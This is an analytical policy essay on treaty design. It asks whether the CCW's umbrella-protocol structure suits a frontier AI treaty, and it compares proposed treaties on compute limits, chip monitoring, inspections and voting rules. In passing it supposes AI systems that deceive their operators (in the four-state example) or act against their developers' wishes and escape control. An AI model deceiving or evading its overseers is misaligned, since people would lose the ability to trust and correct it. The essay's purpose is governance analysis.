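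The September text makes it hard to accept the rest of the argument, that existing law is clear and sufficient. If it were, governments that rely on it should have had no difficulty restating it, but Brazil said the text had lost its reference to the existing ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. Existing law also differs between states. Türkiye pointed out that it has not joined Additional Protocol I, which requires legal reviews of new weapons, and it refused to treat the report's rules as customary law. Austria warned that without common rules, each country would interpret the law in its own way.

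The governments that opposed a protocol therefore seem to have done so mainly because autonomous weapons have military value, and the consensus rule allowed a few of them to block it. Unsettled definitions and the appeal to existing law helped them justify delay, but a better definition or a clearer statement of the law would probably not have changed Russia's answer in November.

### Could states make a treaty elsewhere?

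One option that would keep the talks within the Convention is Article 8, under which a majority of the parties can call a conference on a new protocol. Panama suggested using it in September. The 70 parties that had asked for negotiations would be enough to call the conference, but by the parties' practice it would still have to adopt the protocol by consensus.

The other option is a separate treaty, as with anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Before the conference, Grete Herlofson, who heads the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and other countries to prepare a "parallel process" on that model. They could also ask the General Assembly to begin negotiations, since it decides by majority. Governments already discuss military AI more broadly at separate UN meetings in Geneva, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*. SIPRI (2025) thought states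 might be missing an opportunity to connect those meetings with the talks on autonomous weapons.

Many governments, including some that want a treaty, would rather keep the talks within the Convention. South Africa supports negotiations but cautioned against moving them, because competing forums could deepen the divisions. South Korea and India also warned against separate sets of rules. Singapore argued that a binding treaty would hardly be effective if the states most able to build the weapons stayed out. The October vote suggests that the United States, Russia and Israel would stay out, and perhaps China as well.

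The treaties on mines and cluster munitions still changed their members' behavior. Norway's plan for separate talks also led the United States to ask for negotiations inside the Convention, and a credible plan for a treaty on autonomous weapons might put similar pressure on the experts before 2028.

A separate treaty would be harder to apply to autonomous weapons. Members of the earlier treaties could count their mines and destroy them in front of witnesses. A drone that needs a person's approval for each strike may look the same as one that does not, and a software update could remove the need for approval. Investigators who found the wreckage might not be able to tell whether a person had chosen the target, especially without a rule on traceability. It would therefore be harder for members to show that they had kept the treaty and for outsiders to shame those who used the weapons.

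The new mandate also lets governments that prefer the Convention argue for waiting until the experts finish in 2028, while the weapons spread and more armies come to depend on them. Brazil, which still considers the Convention the best place for rules, told the preparatory committee that rules could not be postponed indefinitely. A separate treaty depends on how many of the 163 states that voted for negotiations in October are willing to start them without the main military powers.

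## What would this design mean for a treaty on frontier AI?

As of late 2026, no treaty limits how powerful an AI system anyone may train. The CCW's mandate on autonomous weapons does not cover general-purpose AI. Researchers have proposed several treaties for such systems, some with the same umbrella structure as the CCW.

### Existing agreements on AI

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, began negotiating the first binding international treaty on AI in 2022 and finished about two years later, according to *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), a report from the Berlin think tank GPPi. Eleven observer states also took part. By December 2024, the European Union and ten states, including the United States and the United Kingdom, had signed the treaty, according to Meyer's *The first international treaty on AI governance* (2024).

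The treaty covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law but does little about frontier AI. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) points out that the treaty makes exceptions for national defence, national security, private companies and work done before a system's release. Other states can join only if all the parties consent. GPPi expects the treaty's value to depend on whether states outside Europe ratify it.

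The broader agreements are not binding. In 2023 the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledges that AI poses significant risks and calls for cooperation (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, 2024). The UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024, one led by the United States and one by China. The UN has since set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) urges the Dialogue to combine the scattered initiatives in one framework instrument with annexes that governments can negotiate.

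### What the proposals put in the main text

Developers train an AI system by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations on specialised chips, and more operations generally produce a more capable system. Most proposals for limiting frontier AI therefore set a maximum number of operations. An early draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), took its principles partly from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

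Cass-Beggs and colleagues, at a Canadian think tank, chose a design closer to the CCW's. Their main text would set shared objectives and principles and create a conference of the parties. The specific rules would be in protocols that states sign separately. The first protocol would deal with catastrophic risks and sort AI systems into four tiers. Systems with negligible risk would face no international rules, and those with manageable risk would need a licence. Only a joint international laboratory could develop systems in the third tier, and nobody could develop those in the fourth until they could be made safe.

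Villalobos and Maas cite the CCW as a framework treaty that bridged a political divide, but they prefer a hybrid. Its main text would set detailed rules where states already agree, provide for basic verification, and list further protocols that the parties must negotiate, perhaps by fixed dates. They suggest banning highly advanced systems that can plan far ahead, might pursue goals their developers did not intend, or are very easy to misuse. However, their evidence that states agree on such bans is thin. It consists largely of resolutions calling for AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy", which a government can vote for without accepting any specific limit.

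The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) believes that AI far more capable than people, often called superintelligence, would probably cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, its researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty with no optional parts. It would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. The lower figure is strict by current standards, since about thirty models had already used more than 10^25 operations by 2025, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026).

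| Proposal | Main text | Left for later | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cass-Beggs and colleagues | Objectives, principles, a conference of the parties | All specific rules, in separate protocols | A council under the safety protocol; no voting rule |
| Villalobos and Maas | Broad duties, some bans, basic verification | Disputed subjects, in protocols listed in advance | No voting rule |
| Scher and colleagues | Limits on training and research, chip monitoring, inspections | Technical details, in annexes | The United States and China, by consensus |

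MIRI's plan is also gradual, but it adds the parts over time. The United States and China would begin with a joint promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure. They would then warn each other of major training runs, test ways of checking compliance with limits, and only later conclude the full treaty. Every state that joined would have to accept the whole treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) concede in a July version of their paper that the political will for this does not yet exist.

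### If one state stays out

The CCW's optional protocols work because a rule on using a weapon benefits any two states that accept it. If both promise not to drop napalm near civilians, each protects the other's population, whatever a third country does.

A limit on training is different, because it gives the states that accept it little protection if a capable state stays out. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped without making others comply, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The limit would still gain some time, but the states that accepted it would lose their lead to those that did not.

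Article 7 of the CCW could not fix this. It lets a state follow a protocol towards some enemies and not others, but a state could not apply a limit on training AI systems so selectively. A training limit would work more like the laser protocol's ban on transfers, which a party must follow everywhere.

How much a single holdout matters depends on the danger. If the main risks are accidents and misuse that mostly hurt the country responsible, a limit among willing states protects their own people. If one uncontrolled system could harm everyone, as MIRI believes, a limit that leaves out a leading developer would not keep anyone safe for long. Experts disagree about whether one could. In a 2023 survey of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Even a government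 that dismisses extinction has a reason to refuse a limit its rivals have not accepted, since it could fall behind them economically and militarily.

Other rules on AI would suit optional protocols better. For example, states that report dangerous incidents to each other learn from those reports even if some countries keep their own incidents secret.

### Consensus or majority

If a frontier AI treaty copied the CCW's consensus practice, any leading developer could refuse a training limit and also block the others from adopting one.

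One alternative is majority adoption with a right to opt out. The parties vote, and a new rule binds all of them except those that object by a deadline. The whaling convention of 1946 works this way. In 1982 its members voted by the required three-quarters majority to halt commercial whaling, but Norway objected and still hunts whales. Under a consensus rule, Norway could have blocked the halt for everyone. A party that wants to opt out must also object openly and on time, whereas a CCW party can stay out of a protocol by doing nothing.

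This would be a clear improvement on the CCW for incident reporting or security standards. For a training limit, it would remove the veto, but a state that objected could still opt out, and the states with the most advanced AI are the most likely to object. A treaty could forbid opting out of the training limit, but then a state that leads in AI might refuse to join, since the other members could tighten the limit against its will.

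Scher and colleagues keep consensus but reduce the number of states that have to agree. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the treaty. If each member independently had a 90% chance of accepting a proposal, a council of two would agree 81% of the time and a council of five 59% of the time, while the CCW's 128 parties would almost never all agree. Each great power added to the council would therefore make decisions harder.

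Deadlock among the CCW's members leaves a weapon unregulated, but under the draft it would stop a training run above 10^22 operations, because each such run would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector. The technical body could revise the treaty's definitions and limits unless the United States or China vetoed the change. In an emergency, its director could change a limit immediately, and the change would last thirty days.

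Consensus would do more harm to inspections. The draft lets members request short-notice inspections of suspicious sites, but the council must approve each one by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own data centres. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the draft cites as its model, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes against it. The draft relies on the two countries' intelligence services to make up for this weakness.

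A council of two would also deter other states from joining, because they would have to follow limits they could not vote on. India has stayed out of the Budapest Convention on cybercrime partly because it had no role in negotiating it, according to Villalobos and Maas. But Scher and colleagues expect nearly every country to join in response to American and Chinese influence, access to AI infrastructure and, if necessary, sanctions.

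### What would the treaty cover?

A frontier AI system has no single purpose that a treaty could name. Suppose a protocol banned AI "specifically designed" to attack computer networks, and a company trained a system to write and repair software. The same skill would let the system find weaknesses in other people's networks, but the ban would not apply because the company built it for programmers, just as Protocol III does not apply to smoke shells.

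Scher and colleagues define superintelligence by what it could do, namely plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that, so they would have the treaty treat exceeding the training limits without authorisation as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. An accuser would have to prove only how many operations the developer had used. Arms control treaties often set numerical thresholds for the same reason. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground nuclear tests below 150 kilotons, and amended Protocol II uses eight grams of iron as its standard for whether a mine is detectable.

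A limit on computing operations becomes outdated quickly, whereas eight grams of iron will give a mine detector the same signal in twenty years. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the operations needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take about 4 × 10^21 in five years. That is below the draft's monitoring threshold, so a developer could train it without telling anyone.

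The draft gives this as a reason to restrict research into better training methods as well as training itself. The technical body's power to lower the limits would also help. At the same rate, the number of operations required would fall by a factor of about 59,000 over ten years, which is less time than the CCW's parties have spent on autonomous weapons.

A capability threshold would not become outdated in this way, because it applies to what the system can do, however the developer built it. Cass-Beggs and colleagues define their four tiers this way and compare them with the standard for nuclear plants, where the chance of severe damage to the reactor core typically has to be below one in 10,000 per year. But engineers can calculate that figure far better than anyone can calculate the risk from a new AI system. Cass-Beggs and colleagues acknowledge that methods for assessing AI are in their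 infancy, and suggest relying on the most cautious reasonable estimate.

Regulators can estimate how many operations a training run will use before it begins, but they can test capabilities only once a system exists, and by then someone may have stolen or misused it. The two kinds of threshold therefore work better together. Regulators could use operations to decide which projects need supervision, and tests during training to decide whether those projects may continue. A limit on training would still not cover the improvements that developers get by letting a finished system compute for longer before it answers.

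### Checking a training run

Outsiders can see a napalm attack, but to them, training a dangerous AI system looks like any other work in a data centre. A compliance mechanism like the one the CCW adopted in 2006, which relies on states to report on themselves, would therefore do almost nothing to reassure a suspicious rival.

Some verification is possible because training a frontier system takes thousands of expensive chips, which come from a narrow supply chain. According to MIRI, the American company Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines TSMC uses. Scher and colleagues propose tracking every new chip and moving existing clusters into monitored buildings if they have more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Developers would have to show inspectors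 their code and data before any training run that needed approval.

The cluster limit makes the ban on large runs easier to enforce than the monitoring threshold. By the draft's figures, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. At full speed they would need two years to reach the ban's limit of 10^24 operations, but about a week to reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22. A company with an unmonitored cluster could therefore exceed the monitoring threshold in secret, and inspectors would have to depend on honest reporting or informers.

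Algorithms are harder to track than chips, since researchers can develop them without a large data centre. The draft would use interviews, intelligence and whistleblower protection, on the grounds that perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do the relevant research. These methods seem the least reliable part of the plan, because a government that wanted to cheat could classify the work and threaten anyone who talked, although the draft offers informers asylum.

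Villalobos and Maas want verification to start immediately rather than wait for a protocol. They cite an Article XII of the CCW as an example of strong compliance rules, but the CCW has only eleven articles and no such rules. They probably meant the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose Article XII lets its members act against a violator. The CCW's history still supports their main point, because it suggests that states may never agree on compliance rules they leave for later.

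### Staff, money and speed

A staff of two, like the CCW's, could run a register of AI incidents but could not supervise data centres. Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose five bodies: a council for political decisions, a scientific commission, an agency to set and monitor standards, a laboratory, and an adjudicator for disputes. They recommend leaving most of these to the safety protocol so that states can agree on the main text quickly. But governments would have to settle the hardest questions about money and powers after the easy agreement was in place.

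Scher and colleagues would create the technical body in the treaty itself. A government accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. The CCW has no deadline for such a reply. In 2025 its parties waited months for someone to chair a meeting, and AI inspectors could not wait that long.

The inspectors would also need to keep working when a government paid late, whereas the experts on autonomous weapons had to stop work in 2017 for that reason. Under the draft, the Executive Council's members pay for the regular budget, so at first two rival governments would fund the inspection of their own data centres. Either could weaken the inspectors by withholding its share. Dividing the cost among all parties, as the CCW does, would make the inspectors less dependent on any one of them.

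### Using AI and building it

A frontier AI treaty could regulate how states use AI systems, as the CCW does with weapons, without restricting what they build. Governments would find this easier to accept because they would not have to open their data centres to inspectors. Some useful rules take this form. MIRI's plan, for example, begins with a promise not to attack critical infrastructure.

Rules on use depend on the owner controlling the weapon. A napalm bomb does nothing until someone drops it, so an army can keep thousands and still obey Protocol III. If an AI system could act against its developer's wishes, owning it would itself be dangerous. Someone could also steal the system and use it. Scher and colleagues add that once a dangerous system exists, governments would have to control how people run it as well as how developers train new ones, which would require more intrusive monitoring.

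One proposal for a treaty on superintelligence cites the ban on blinding lasers as a precedent for stopping a technology in advance, but criticizes its wording as too weak because it lets a state develop and test the weapons. The proposal's draft treaty forbids any activity that would "materially advance toward" superintelligence, because nobody knows at what point further progress would become irreversible.

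Rules on development also make leaving more dangerous. A country that leaves the Mine Ban Convention has to buy or make new mines and lay them before they affect anyone, while a country leaving an AI treaty might already have the chips and need only start a training run. The MIRI draft requires a year's notice, as the CCW does, but during that year the other members could take steps to make sure the departing state did not keep the means to build superintelligence. A government that had decided to leave would be unlikely to cooperate.

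### Four states and three protocols

Suppose a frontier AI treaty copies the CCW's structure and has three protocols: one on reporting dangerous incidents, one on model security (preventing theft of the files that contain a trained system), and one limiting training. A state must accept at least two protocols. That allows four combinations, and four states each choose a different one.

| State | Its position | Incident reporting | Model security | Training limit |
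|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Trains the most capable systems | Yes | Yes | No |
| B | Six months behind A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C | Has large data centres and hides its failures | No | Yes | Yes |
| D | Has a small AI industry that publishes its models | Yes | No | Yes |

**Under the CCW's rules**, the incident protocol works among A, B and D. If one of A's systems deceives its operators, A reports it, and B and D know to look for the same problem. C neither sends nor receives reports, but its absence does not make them less useful to the others.

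The security protocol protects the models of A, B and C, but D's companies can still publish theirs for anyone to copy. This does little harm while those companies are far behind. If one of them catches up with A, the other three states' precautions will matter much less, because nobody can recall a published model.

The training limit binds B, C and D. It prevents A's companies from doing their largest training runs in C's data centres, which is some help, but A can still do them in its own. If B has already reached the limit, it has to stop while A continues. Leaving takes a year's notice, so even if B gave notice on the first day, A could be eighteen months ahead by the time B resumed. B's government can foresee this and would probably refuse the protocol, leaving only C and D, which were not about to exceed the limit anyway.

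All of this assumes that A let the others adopt the limit. Under a consensus rule, A could have blocked the limit and still joined the treaty by accepting the other two protocols.

If the limit is in the main text, no state can join without accepting it. If A joins, B no longer has to fear that A will legally overtake it. If A refuses, the treaty also loses A's incident reports and security commitments, and B may stay out as well. While the states still work by consensus, A could also demand a higher limit in exchange for not blocking the text, and might get one so high that it would not restrict A for years.

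The treaty could protect B by entering into force only after both A and B had ratified it. The CCW's negotiators rejected a similar condition for the five permanent members of the Security Council. They were right to do so for rules on weapon use, since twenty willing states could benefit from such rules without the five. But B would lose by being bound before A. The drawback of the condition is that it would let A delay the treaty indefinitely. The 1996 ban on nuclear tests cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, and it still has not done so.

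Suppose the treaty also allows majority adoption, with three votes out of four being enough. B, C and D can adopt the limit over A's objection, and later lower it as training methods improve. A can no longer weaken the text by threatening to block it. But A now has another reason to stay out, because the other three could vote to tighten a limit that restricts A more than them. Letting A opt out would keep it in the treaty, but B would again be competing with a state that had no limit.

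| Design | What it gains | What it may lose |
|---|---|---|
| The CCW's rules | A joins, reports incidents and secures its models | A limit on A; perhaps any training limit at all |
| Limit in the main text, by consensus | The same limit for every member | A, and then B; or a strict limit, if A bargains |
| Limit in the main text, by majority, with opt-outs | A text that A cannot block | A's compliance, and then B's support |
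| Limit in the main text, by majority, without opt-outs | A limit that members can adopt and update | A, which the others could outvote |

These designs change only what A loses by refusing a limit, not whether it wants one. Villalobos and Maas suggest making access to markets and to some of AI's benefits depend on compliance. In the example, C could close its data centres to A's companies, which would matter if A lacked chips or electricity at home.

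Scher and colleagues' draft treaty goes much further by denying AI chips to states outside it and allowing members, as a last resort, to sabotage or bomb facilities where someone is trying to build superintelligence. No CCW protocol contains anything similar. The threat of attack might stop a small country, but attacking a nuclear-armed state's data centres could start the kind of catastrophe the treaty is meant to prevent. And because the treaty's Executive Council decides by consensus, the United States or China could block a finding that its own attack was unjustified.

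### The case for separate protocols

Supporters of the umbrella form argue that governments should be able to deal with easier subjects before they agree on the hardest one. A state could begin by reporting incidents and accept stricter rules once it trusted the system. France and the United States joined the CCW first and later accepted its limits on incendiary weapons, though two cases do not prove that other states would do the same for AI.

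The form also leaves room for risks that nobody expected. The CCW's parties, for example, added a ban on blinding lasers without rewriting the rest of the treaty. Villalobos and Maas make a similar argument about AI. Governments don't know enough to regulate a new technology well, and by the time they do, people depend on it and resist change. A detailed treaty drafted too early could lock in the wrong rules for decades, since states seldom manage to amend large treaties.

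Failure to agree on one protocol also leaves the others in force. The CCW's existing rules still applied after talks on anti-vehicle mines failed. If a dispute over a training limit ended an entire AI treaty, states would lose whatever they had agreed on incidents and security.

Villalobos and Maas see another advantage in one broad treaty. Without it, the United States and its allies might write safety rules that preserved their lead, while China and developing countries wrote rules that emphasised sharing AI's benefits. A shared main text might prevent that split, although members could recreate it inside the treaty by choosing entirely different protocols.

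The main objection is delay. Villalobos and Maas count eleven years between the entry into force of the UN climate convention and that of its Kyoto Protocol, and ten between the biodiversity convention and its first protocol. For the ozone convention and its Montreal Protocol, the gap was about four months. Protocols can therefore move quickly when the important governments want them to, but a list of protocols with deadlines would not make those governments willing. Governments can honor a promise to negotiate and still agree on nothing for years, as the talks on autonomous weapons show.

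Villalobos and Maas also warn that a vague main treaty can give the illusion of regulation. Some states might join it to improve their reputation and refuse every protocol with real duties. The CCW's two-protocol minimum partly prevents this, but in the example, state A met the minimum and still avoided the only rule that would have slowed it down. Separate protocols are therefore a good choice for rules that help whoever accepts them. A training limit would need to be in the main text or in its own treaty among the states that can exceed it.

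### Are weapons treaties the wrong comparison?

Armies buy weapons, but private companies build most frontier AI and sell it to hospitals, schools and offices. A government that accepts a limit on training AI may therefore give up medical research and economic growth, while one that gives up blinding lasers loses only a small military option. For this reason, Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose protocols on sharing AI's benefits as well as on its dangers, and compare their plan with international cooperation on climate change, aviation and nuclear energy. The CCW's negotiators had no such benefits to offer reluctant states.

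The danger from AI may also fall on different people. An army that drops napalm hurts its enemy, and the law restrains it for the victims' sake. A government that lost control of an AI system could be among the first victims. Leaders who believed this would have a selfish reason to stop. Russia, which rejects limits on autonomous weapons, has no such reason to accept them. Scher and colleagues rely on leaders coming to see the danger of AI this way. If they did, agreement on AI would be easier than the CCW's record suggests.

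But if leaders continue to see AI mainly as a source of power, the comparison is closer. The CCW's parties gave up blinding lasers, which armies hardly needed, but they have not given up autonomous weapons. Frontier AI has far more uses than either. Governments would also want to keep systems that could help them win a war, and the Council of Europe's AI treaty already exempts national defence.

The CCW is also a poor model because of the number of countries involved. Dozens of states own mines and incendiary weapons, whereas most frontier development is in the United States and China. The arms control agreements between Washington and Moscow may be a better guide, and Scher and colleagues borrow from several of them. Two governments can bargain directly over numbers and inspections without asking 126 others. That advantage may not last. If training a given system keeps getting cheaper, many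 more countries will be able to build what only two can build now, and their consent will matter too.
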